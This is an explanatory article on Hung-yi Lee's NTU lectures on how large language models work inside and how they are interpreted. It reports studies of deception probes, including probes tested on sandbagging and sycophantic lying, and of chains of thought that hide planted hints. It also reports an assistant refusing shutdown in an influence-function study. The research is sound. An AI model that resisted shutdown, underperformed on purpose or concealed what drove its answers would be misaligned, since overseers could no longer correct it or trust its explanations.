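# Hung-yi Lee's lectures on what large language models "think"

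## The four lectures and the workings they explain

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at National Taiwan University (NTU) in Taipei. Between May 2024 and September 2025 he gave four public lectures in Mandarin on what happens inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The title of the first is a question about what these models are "thinking", and the quotation marks are Lee's. The lectures cover many of the methods researchers use to study this: measuring which words an answer depended on, looking for facts in a model's internal numbers, asking the model to explain itself, and altering its internals to see what changes. These methods provide different kinds of evidence, and some show less than they seem to.

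Lee's own research is on speech and language processing. According to National Taiwan University's *Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅)* page, he received his doctorate there in 2012 and was a visiting scientist at MIT in 2013 and 2014. His YouTube channel on deep learning has over 350,000 subscribers, according to the university's *Principal Investigator* page, which profiles staff at its AI research centre.

### Courses and audiences

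| Lecture | Scheduled date | Course | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large language models are "thinking" | 3 May 2024 | Introduction to Generative AI | Students who have tried ChatGPT, with no background in AI, mathematics or programming |
| The inner workings of large language models | 14 March 2025 | Machine Learning | Students who already know the Transformer, the design behind most current language models |
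| Model editing | 2 May 2025 | Machine Learning | The same class, seven weeks later |
| Inner workings in one class | 26 September 2025 | Introduction to Generative AI and Machine Learning | ChatGPT users and complete beginners |

Two of the four lectures fit the label "for lay audiences". The 2024 course has no prerequisites, and Lee says in its introduction, *生成式人工智慧導論*, that it can be a student's first AI course. He promised a place to every applicant from the College of Liberal Arts, on the same terms as the engineers. He tells them that generative AI is like a magic show and that the course explains how the tricks work.

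The fall 2025 course was meant to reach even more people. The official description, National Taiwan University's *主導課程八：生成式人工智慧與機器學習導論*, gives a planned enrollment of 2,080 students, with 1,000 at NTU and 20 at each partner school, which implies 54 partners. The course rules from National Taiwan University (2025) provide for public livestreams, recordings and slides, and students who cannot program can still get at least six marks out of ten by following the assistants' instructions. Calling it a beginner course needs a little qualification, because the listing at one partner, Tunghai University's *生成式人工智慧與機器學習導論*, includes a warning that "some in-depth parts may require a little more thought". That seems fair for the September lecture, which gets to matrices and dot products within its first twenty slides.

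The March and May 2025 lectures belong to the course listed on National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025) page, between sessions on AI agents, pretraining and reasoning. The March slides, National Taiwan University's *大型語言模型內部運作機制* ("The inner mechanisms of large language models"), are explicitly for an audience that knows the Transformer's architecture, and they link to older recordings for anyone who does not. A newcomer would do better to start with the September lecture, which covers most of the background the March one requires.

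Lee appears not to have lectured on the subject since. The schedule on National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) page has no interpretability lecture, though model editing remains as homework. Two lectures have titles about going deep into the model's architecture, but one is about making models run faster and the other is about handling very long inputs.

### Three meanings of "black box"

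Lee begins the 2024 lecture by telling chatbots that he is about to shut them down, then takes up the common complaint that AI is a black box. In the lecture's slides, *大型語言模型在「想」什麼呢？* (National Taiwan University), he separates three different complaints that people make when they call AI a black box.

A model's transparency is how much its developer has published about it. Outsiders may know nothing about the model, or they may have its parameters, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. They may also have the training data and a description of the training process, as with Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. A student's notes on the lecture, *李宏毅_生成式導論 2024_第11講*, put GPT and Gemini in the first group and LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral in the second.

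Another complaint is that nobody can read the model's reasoning directly. Lee calls a model "interpretable" if somebody can. His example is a small decision tree, a chart of questions in which each answer leads to the next question. A reader can follow the branches to see the reason for the result. He then shows a tree too large for anyone to follow, which makes it hard to divide types of model neatly into readable and unreadable. The student concluded that interpretability is not very clearly defined.

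Explainability, Lee's remaining sense, requires only that someone can give a reason for the output. He writes that there is no standard for a good reason because it depends on the audience, and illustrates this with a joke. A language model receives a prompt asking which class Hung-yi Lee is in, and continues it with "Daikin". The explanation is an advertisement for Daikin air conditioners. The student reports having to repeat the prompt aloud several times before laughing, and a listener who doesn't know the advertisement won't laugh.

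Lee focuses the course on explainability. His only stated argument is that language models are "Not interpretable", but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Publishing a model's parameters makes it transparent, but no one can read billions of numbers the way they can read a small decision tree. That leaves constructing explanations and checking whether they are good enough for the people who want them.

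An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be wrong about what the model did. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output, and explainability in Lee's sense does not require it. Much of the argument over individual methods is about this gap between satisfying and faithful explanations, and following it requires knowing what the process is.

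### From a sentence to the next token

A language model continues unfinished text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, such as a word or part of one. Lee compares this process to a word-chain game in the opening lecture of the fall 2025 course, *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理* ("The principles of generative AI in one class"). Given the question "Which is the highest mountain in Taiwan?", a model might produce 玉. It then takes the question plus 玉 as input and produces 山, which completes the name Yushan (玉山). Finally, it produces a marker that ends the answer.

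In the slides for the September lecture, *一堂課看懂語言模型內部運作* ("The inner workings of language models in one class"), Lee follows the computation behind one such step. His example sentence is 今天天氣真好！ ("The weather is really nice today!"). For simplicity, he treats each Chinese character as one token, but notes that real systems do not. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in his example, and the two occurrences of 天 have the same number.

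The model uses that number to look up an entry in the embedding table, a large matrix that holds one list of numbers, or vector, for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors are parameters the model learned in training. Tokens with similar meanings have similar vectors, and a token always starts with the same vector, whatever text surrounds it.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token, and from the first layer onwards the output vectors depend on context. Lee's example is 蘋果, which means both the fruit and the company. In 使用蘋果 ("use Apple") and 來吃蘋果 ("come and eat an apple"), the last character has the same vector when it enters the first layer but different vectors when it leaves. A token's vector at a given layer is called a representation, and most of the methods in the lectures examine or alter representations.

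**Attention** is the step inside a layer that moves information between tokens. Lee demonstrates it with 兩顆青蘋果 ("two green apples"), computing attention for the last character, 果. The model multiplies the vector for 果 by one matrix to get a "query", and every token's vector by another matrix to get its "key". The dot product of the query and a token's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is a score for how much that token should affect 果.

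A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total, which here is about 36.6. The weights are all positive and add up to one.

| Token | Role in the phrase | Score *s* | *e* to the power *s* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 兩 | two | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 顆 | measure word for round things | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
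| 青 | green | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.33 |
| 蘋 | first character of "apple" | 3 | 20.09 | 0.55 |
| 果 | second character of "apple" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.07 |

A third matrix turns each token's vector into a "value", and the output for 果 is the sum of the five values, weighted in these proportions. About a third of the output therefore comes from "green".

The scores so far don't account for distance, which would be a problem in a phrase like 青山綠水紅蘋果 ("green hills, green waters, red apples"), where 青 has nothing to do with the apples. Lee gives the standard remedy, which is to add a vector for each token's position to the token's own vector. In practice, each token also draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last character can use the whole phrase, while 兩 gets nothing from the apples that come after it. Computation grows with the length of the input, which is why a model can take only a limited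 amount of text.

One set of weights can capture only one sort of influence, so a layer runs several sets, or "heads", side by side and combines their outputs. Lee describes the head in the table as handling adjectives and adds another for quantities, whose weights are 0.80 on 兩, 0.20 on 顆 and zero on the rest. These roles are a teaching aid. Nobody assigns roles to the heads of a real model, and finding out what a head does takes research. Even in the toy example, the "adjective" head puts more weight on 蘋, the other half of the word, than on the adjective, so inferring a head's purpose directly from its weights is risky.

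**Feed-forward layers and neurons.** After attention, each token's vector goes through a feed-forward step on its own. The model multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a fixed vector, and replaces every negative number with zero. Lee's example turns −0.5, 1.5 and −3.1 into 0, 1.5 and 0. A second step of the same form follows. Each number in such an output comes from one neuron. With three inputs, a neuron computes

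y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b),

where the w's and b are parameters and ReLU is the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. There is no more to a neuron than this weighted sum, so any meaning it has must come from the inputs that make it large and from what later layers do with the result. For scale, National Taiwan University's March 2025 slides give 4,096 neurons per layer for LLaMA 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, counting one for each number in a layer's output vector.

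**The residual stream.** The March lecture adds something that the September one leaves out. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. The model adds the layer's result to the layer's input and passes on the sum:

new representation = old representation + what the layer contributes.

The residual stream is a running total to which, in Lee's description, each layer just adds a little something. This matters for interpretability because a vector from the middle of the stack is an unfinished version of the final one, so there is some hope of reading both with the same tools.

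After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by a matrix called the "LM head" to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Many models reuse the embedding table as the LM head. In those models, a token's score is the dot product of the final vector and that token's embedding, so the layers have in effect been moving the vector towards the next token's embedding.

The model again uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, but first divides every score by a new setting, the temperature T, before applying the exponential. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. If the five scores in the table were for possible next words, raising T from 1 to 2 would lower the largest probability from 0.55 to 0.39 and raise the probability of 兩 from 0.03 to 0.09.

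The system then draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In Lee's example, 智 (as in "artificial intelligence") has a probability of 0.5 after 人工 ("artificial"), and 呼 (as in "artificial respiration") has 0.2. Because the draw is random, the same question can get differently worded answers. The reply about the mountain may begin with 玉, or with the opening character of "It is" or "The answer". Lee says it will hardly ever begin with 三, the first character of 三明治 ("sandwich").

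All of this describes a model that has already been trained. Lee opens both the March and September lectures by saying that the class will not train any models, and in September he adds that they will observe models others have trained. Some of the tools he teaches are themselves small trained networks, but the parameters of the language model under study stay fixed except in model editing, the subject of the May lecture.

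### Watching, asking and changing

Lee sorts his material in more than one way. According to the student's notes, he ended the 2024 lecture by dividing the methods into analysing embeddings, which requires an open model, and letting the model explain itself, which leaves the listener to decide whether to believe it. The March lecture is organised by size, from one neuron to a layer to a group of neurons, with a last part on letting the model speak. Sorting the methods by what the investigator does is more useful for judging evidence, because that largely determines which conclusions follow.

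Suppose a model translates 兩顆青蘋果 as "two green apples", and an investigator wants to know where "green" came from. Without changing the model, she can blank out characters in the input, look at the attention weights, or test whether the vector for 果 carries information about colour. Blanking out 青 tests whether the translation depends on that character, but doesn't explain the steps in between. Finding colour information in the vector shows where it is inside the model, but not that the model used it.

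She can also ask the model, most simply by typing the question into the chat window, which works even with a closed model. A more technical way, which requires access to the parameters, is to convert the vectors of intermediate layers into words. The model produces the typed answer the same way it produces the translation, one likely token after another, so the answer may read well even if it doesn't describe the computation that took place.

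Changing the model means intervening between input and output, for instance by overwriting the vector for 青 in a middle layer, switching off a neuron, or rewriting some of the parameters. If "green" disappears from the translation, the altered part mattered to it, which is stronger evidence of a cause than watching the model or asking it can give. But "green" will also disappear if the intervention has broken the model, so the researcher has to check that "two" and "apples" are still there.

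## Evidence from watching: which inputs matter and what representations contain

Lee's 2024 lecture begins with methods that do not change the model. Attribution methods look for the words in the prompt, or the texts in the training data, that an output depended on. Others check what information the model's vectors carry.

### Which characters lead to "nice"

Lee's example in the 2024 slides is a model that translates 天氣真好 as "The weather is really nice." "Nice" presumably comes from 好 ("good"). The simplest test, described in the student's notes, is to cover 好 and run the translation again. "Nice" probably came from 好 if it disappears, and 請 ("please") had no effect on it if it remains when 請 is covered instead.

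A sentence with a gap is unlike most of the text a model processes, so "nice" might also disappear because the gap itself disrupts the model. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, describes a method that replaces each word with a plausible alternative instead of masking it. Masking can also miss words that have similar effects. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "brilliant", a model may classify it as positive with either word masked, so masking one word at a time will make it look as if neither mattered.

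Masking needs a new run for every character, while the gradient-based version gets all the scores from one calculation. A researcher computes how much the score for "nice" would change if each number in a character's vector moved very slightly. Combining these derivatives gives one importance score per character:

importance of 好 = size of ∂(score of "nice") / ∂(vector for 好)

This is fast, but it describes only tiny changes, and it fails on the film review for the same reason masking does. Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate the problem with a prediction that depends on "A or B", and present integrated gradients as a remedy. The researcher starts from a blank input, moves gradually towards the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way. Early on that path, neither word is strong enough to settle the answer alone, so both get some credit.

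Lee's third option is to read the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. According to the student's notes, if the weights behind "nice" concentrate on 翻, 譯 (together "translate") and 好, these characters had the most influence. Researchers have argued about that inference since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often disagreed with gradient scores. They also found that they could substitute very different weights and still get nearly the same prediction, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for it.

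Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for each example separately, without asking whether a trained model could have produced them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to have different weights, those weights were less useful than the originals in a simple diagnostic test. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only possible one or just a plausible one.

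Both papers studied older recurrent networks, and Transformers add two more problems. After a few layers, the vector at 好 already contains information from 天氣, so a large weight on that position isn't necessarily a large weight on the character itself. Each weight also multiplies a value vector, so even a large weight contributes little if that vector is close to zero. Attention weights are probably best used to suggest which characters to mask.

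The first part of the 2024 homework has students draw importance maps with Inseq, a toolkit that supports both gradients and attention. In one student's write-up, *【李宏毅-生成式AI】Spring 2024, HW7*, "George" gets the highest score when the model writes "Washington". That is what anyone would expect, but it reveals little about how the model got there. A model that had only learned that "Washington" often follows "George" could produce the same map as one with detailed knowledge of the first president. (The second part of the homework has ChatGPT score the words itself.)

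### How labels in the examples carry information

Attention analysis looks more convincing when researchers combine it with an intervention. Lee's example involves in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without its parameters changing. The prompt labels "The weather is really nice today" as positive and "My luck is really bad today" as negative, and the model has to label "I feel very happy".

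In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves through a prompt containing labelled examples, using GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient to estimate how much information moved between each pair of tokens. In the early layers, information flowed mostly from the text of each example to its label, and in the later layers it flowed mostly from the labels to the final position, where the model produces its answer. They call the labels "anchors" because the information collects there.

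The researchers then tested the early stage by zeroing each label's attention to the preceding text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially. Doing it in the last five layers, or to random words that weren't labels, made little difference. The evidence for the late stage is only a correlation. In deep layers, the attention on each label predicted the model's choice with an AUROC near 0.8. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen label the model picked scores higher than a randomly chosen label it didn't pick, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

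One of the two practical uses Lee highlights is speed. The labels come before the new question, so their vectors don't depend on it. Wang and colleagues computed these vectors once, stored them, and dropped the rest of the examples. They also had to keep the vectors for formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", because without them the model tended to produce common words like "the" instead of a label. The average speed-up was 1.8 times, and longer examples gave larger gains.

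| Model | Accuracy with full examples | Accuracy with stored vectors | Speed-up across four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 51.9% | 45.0% | 1.1 to 2.5 times |
| GPT-J | 56.8% | 55.6% | 1.5 to 2.9 times |

Wang and colleagues call the loss in performance minimal, which is fair for GPT-J but understates the drop of almost seven points for GPT2-XL. The other use is predicting mistakes. GPT2-XL tended to confuse categories whose labels had similar key vectors, such as "description" and "entity" in a task on types of question.

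These were also weak models. With one example per category, GPT2-XL scored 15% on a task with four emotions, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The study covers only classification, and it isn't clear that a much more capable model would depend on labels in the same way.

### Which training texts lie behind an answer

Lee comes back to his opening shutdown threat with Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, who looked for the training texts behind a model's refusal to be shut down. The direct method would be to add or remove one text, retrain the model and compare the answers, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of texts. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

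influence of text *z* on answer *q* ≈ ∇log p(*q*) · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇log p(*z*)

Here ∇log p(*z*) is a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction in which training on *z* pushes the model. ∇log p(*q*) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. If the two directions agree, *z* supports the answer. The matrix G accounts for how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in the parameters, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. G has a row and a column for every parameter, so the researchers had to approximate it for models of up to 52 billion parameters, and they included only the feed-forward layers. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, but values above 0.1 were rare.

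In one exchange, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For an 810-million-parameter model, the training texts that most influenced the answer merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind Hal, their ship's computer. The second was about a man near death in a desert.

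The study supports a weaker claim than the student's notes, which say the model resists shutdown because it has read science fiction. No single text contributed much to the refusal, and the researchers searched only a fraction of the training data. The refusal also came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed the influences on a model without that fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues think imitation is the simplest explanation and describe their results as "weak evidence" against sophisticated planning. They note that if a model had learned to plan from a great many examples, no single one would necessarily stand out.

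Lee also describes how the researchers translated the shutdown exchange and a second query into Korean and Turkish, then checked whether the ten most influential English texts for each query also influenced the translated versions. In the smallest model, these texts had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. This suggests that larger models use what they learn in English when working in other languages, although two queries is a small sample.

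The same study has an odd result about order. An English passage followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin answer, but only 0.030 when the translation came first. Grosse and colleagues suggest why models might really learn this way, but they also say influence functions could be missing something, since the estimate only covers small changes around the finished model.

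Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, later found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. Their most basic objection is that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further work in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting texts.

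*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful check. It compares a model trained on sentences with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, with a model trained without any of those sentences. If only the first model learned the property, a working influence function should pick out the sentences withheld from the second. On average the top-ranked texts were relevant, but they did not always contain the property. The models were small and of the GPT-2 type, so the result may not transfer to a model of 52 billion parameters. Still, it suggests treating a list like the one with Hal as a set of texts to investigate.

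### Probing for parts of speech

Attribution connects an output to its sources. Probing looks at what the model's vectors contain along the way, and Lee introduces it with parts of speech:

1. Take sentences in which people have labelled each word. In "how are you today", "are" is a verb and "you" is a pronoun.
2. Run the sentences through the language model and save each token's vector at one layer.
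3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the part of speech from the vector alone.
4. Test the probe on vectors from new sentences, such as "I am a student".

On Lee's slide, success means the layer has information about parts of speech, and failure means it doesn't. He then asks the class what might be wrong with this interpretation.

The student's notes include the easier problem, which is how to interpret a probe's failure. The probe may have had too little data or too simple a form to read what was there, so its failure is weak evidence about the model.

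Success is harder to interpret because the probe might have learned the task itself. Any vector that identifies the word "you" lets a probe memorise that "you" is a pronoun, even if the language model does nothing with grammar. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word a random label and training the same probe on those labels. If it does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on real ones is weak evidence about the model. Words like "watch", which can be a noun or a verb, make a better test because the probe needs information from the context.

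### Layers, training and maps

The best-known layer study in the lecture is by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), who trained probes on all 12 layers of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The probes detected surface properties such as sentence length best in the early layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the later ones. This resembles the order in which a linguistics textbook would analyse a sentence, though BERT may not work that way.

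Lee follows this with two later papers and the label "input dependent". According to the student's notes, the stages are hard to separate cleanly. One reason to expect this is that the residual stream can keep information readable many layers after the one that computed it. The layer where a probe works best may only be the one where the information is easiest to extract.

Researchers can also probe a model while it is still learning, which Lee calls language model "embryology". In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020), Chiang, Huang and Lee followed ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, through its training. The model learned to predict different parts of speech at different speeds. Its knowledge of language and of the world did not steadily improve, so a later version could do worse than an earlier one on a particular test.

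The lecture includes a map from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Gurnee and Tegmark gave place names to models from Meta's LLaMA family and trained a linear probe to turn the resulting vectors into latitude and longitude. When plotted, the predictions form a recognisable world map. Part of this result comes from the probe's training, since the researchers trained it to find coordinates and it could fit the training places even with random vectors. The evidence that the models' vectors contain location information therefore comes from places the probe had not seen.

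One of Lee's students repeated the exercise for Taiwan's *li* (里), small administrative units within a town or city district. He compared LLaMA with TAIDE, a model trained on more traditional Chinese text, and TAIDE's points matched the real map better. If he fitted both maps the same way, the probe alone can't explain the difference.

### The "lie detector"

Lee's last example of probing is from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), by Azaria and Mitchell. They gave language models true and false statements and trained a classifier on the models' vectors to tell them apart. In Lee's version, the training statements include "The Earth goes around the Sun" (true) and "Ice cubes sink in water" (false), and the test statement is about whether people die if they don't drink water. Accuracy averaged between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50%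 for guessing.

The classifier separated true sentences from false ones, so "lie detector" overstates what it did. People wrote the statements and the models only read them, whereas a lie requires a speaker who believes something else. The classifier was fragile even as a truth detector. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that it failed on negated versions of the same statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, help explain that sort of failure. They used linear probes, which learn one weight per number in the vector *h*:

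p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *μ* is the average vector and *w* is the "truth direction". In a 32-layer Llama model, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they nearly always ranked false sentences above true ones. These early probes had apparently learned a feature that tracks truth only in sentences without "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

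Detecting actual deception adds further difficulties. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on insider trading scenarios and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. This probe's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.87, while probes trained on the new settings got 0.87 to 0.95. The model's representations therefore contained information about deception that the original probe missed because it relied on the wrong signals.

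*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper drop. The paper's probes transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer after a user who claims relevant expertise prefers a different one. Some of these changes may not be lies, because deferring to an expert can be sincere. Training one probe on every kind of example restored high scores, but this requires knowing in advance which kinds of lie to include.

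Role-play causes similar trouble. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many failed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the detectors that used internal vectors or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning held up best, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

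The strongest contrary evidence is from *Rift* (2026), where a probe built on one family of models detected deception in two others. A probe trained only on English lies also separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. These results are compatible with the failures because a new language changes the wording of a lie, while the harder tests change why the model says something false. Someone monitoring a deployed model can't know that reason in advance.

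Even if a probe works everywhere, the model may not use what the probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that models can encode properties that are irrelevant to the task they were trained on. Ying and colleagues found a possible example involving truth. When they pushed a model's vectors along truth directions specific to one subject, its confidence in correct answers rose. Pushing along the general direction, which separated true from false in every subject, made its answers slightly worse. The model may therefore hardly use the general signal, even though a probe can read it. Ying and colleagues had to intervene in the model to find this, as researchers do when they remove a neuron to see what stops working.

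## Evidence from the model's own words: asking it, and reading its layers as text

Late in the 2024 lecture, after the probes and the "lie detector", Lee says an easier way to get an explanation is to ask the model, since language models can talk. He asks for a reason, a score for the importance of each word, and a level of confidence. He then warns that the answers are not guaranteed to be credible.

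### Reasons and word scores

According to the student's notes, Lee illustrates asking for a reason by having a model classify an article and then explain its choice. He also has it explain the choice to a child. This fits his view that a good reason depends on the audience, but it should also make us a little suspicious of the explanations, because the classification is the same each time and the differences between them come from the audience.

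Lee cites *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), in which Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and score every word from −1 to 1. In "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each, "offers" and "rare" 0.5 each, and every other word zero.

The researchers compared these scores with two standard methods. Occlusion removes one word at a time, much like the masking test in Lee's translation example. LIME removes random groups of words and estimates each word's contribution from the results. In one test, they deleted each method's top-ranked words and measured how far ChatGPT's confidence in its label fell. When ChatGPT chose the label first, the average fall was 0.27 for both its own scores and LIME, and 0.20 for occlusion. ChatGPT's scores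 were also much faster to produce than LIME's, which took about 20 minutes per sentence.

The methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, but none was clearly the most faithful. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may not be able to tell good explanations from bad ones. Removing one word often made little difference to ChatGPT's confidence, which was only a number that ChatGPT wrote. The tie between methods is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's explanations of its own answers are faithful.

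Asking for scores may also have changed the answers, since a model can behave differently when the prompt changes. Accuracy was 92% when ChatGPT gave only a label, 88% when it gave the label and then scored the words, and 85% when it scored the words first. These differences are small for a test of 100 sentences.

The second part of the 2024 homework uses nearly the same prompts. Students give ChatGPT a glowing film review and ask it for a reason and then for word scores. The write-up *【李宏毅-生成式AI】Spring 2024, HW7* calls both answers reasonable because words like "compelling" and "powerful" scored highly. But anyone who reads English would pick those words, so their high scores only show that the explanation is plausible.

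*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same gap in three smaller models. The words the models picked out matched human judgement well but did not always describe the models' decision process. Counterfactuals worked better, and they can be tested. The researcher asks the model for a slightly altered review that would get the opposite label, then runs the altered review to see if it does. Each one needs this test because some fail.

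### Confidence and calibration

Lee's slide on confidence shows two different numbers. Asked whether "I is good" contains a grammatical error, the model outputs "yes" with a probability of 0.5. For "How is you?", the prompt also requests a confidence score, and the model outputs "yes, confidence score: 0.95". The 0.5 comes from the softmax step that chooses the next token, while the 0.95 is part of the generated text.

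A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A common measure of the shortfall, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, then ten at 60% and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

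The student's notes overstate the two papers Lee cites when they say research has found these confidence scores to be accurate. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the confidence that chatbots wrote down with the probabilities of their answers, estimated by sampling each answer ten times. The written confidence was usually better calibrated. On trivia questions, it reduced the calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often reduced the error further. But on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, ChatGPT's error was 0.389 with a single guess.

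Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the confidence levels models write in their answers are unreliable. Most were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but accuracy was much lower. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4.

A low calibration error can mislead. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-4 reasoned step by step, got 93.6% right and gave its confidence as 100% every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but the confidence scores couldn't help identify the wrong answers. On the same problems, agreement among five GPT-3.5 answers to each question separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for a single written confidence score.

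The two papers are compatible, because written confidence can be better calibrated than a model's own probabilities and still be poorly calibrated, especially since the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot helpful tends to make those probabilities less reliable. Both papers tested models from 2023, and Xiong and colleagues found that stronger models did better, so current models may well be better calibrated. Even perfect calibration would only show how likely an answer is to be correct, not how the model reached it.

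### Planted hints

Lee's warning about credibility draws on *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman. An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows the real cause of an answer, so they introduced a known cause themselves.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 answered multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks, writing out their step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) before each answer. Researchers biased the prompts in one of two ways. They either included worked examples with the options rearranged so that the correct answer was always (A), or had the user suggest an answer but ask what the model thought. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

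One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without the bias in the prompt, the model explained that the eighteen-yard box is part of a football pitch and answered correctly. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and that "eighteen" probably belonged to American football or golf. A reader who saw only the second explanation might think the model knew little about football, and would have no reason to suspect the prompt.

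The paper also tested social stereotypes. Each question described two people and gave weak evidence against one of them, and a second version gave that evidence against the other. The models sometimes chose the stereotyped person both times, relying on the evidence in one case and dismissing it in the other. Their explanations did not mention the stereotype.

These models did not generate long reasoning by default, as many newer ones do. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on two that do, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Its researchers put hints in questions and looked at cases where the model used them. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the work, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that the rates fell to 20% and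 29% on potentially harmful prompts, and that the models also disclosed hints less often on harder questions. However, the models could answer without writing out their reasoning. They may be less able to leave things out when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found much higher rates. Across 12 open models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced the answer. The lowest rate was 39.7% and the highest 89.9%. I would be careful about reading this as progress, because DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its figure in Anthropic's test. The scoring matters a lot too. A second method raised the average to 82.6% and reversed the order of two related models:

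| Model | First scoring method | Second scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right for some cases, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others accurately, and no explanation of billions of calculations will be complete. The argument is weaker for the Rooney answer, where the model gave a false account of football that supported the suggested option.

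Asking a model what it would do has a similar weakness, because what it says when asked may differ from what it does.

### Reports of internal states

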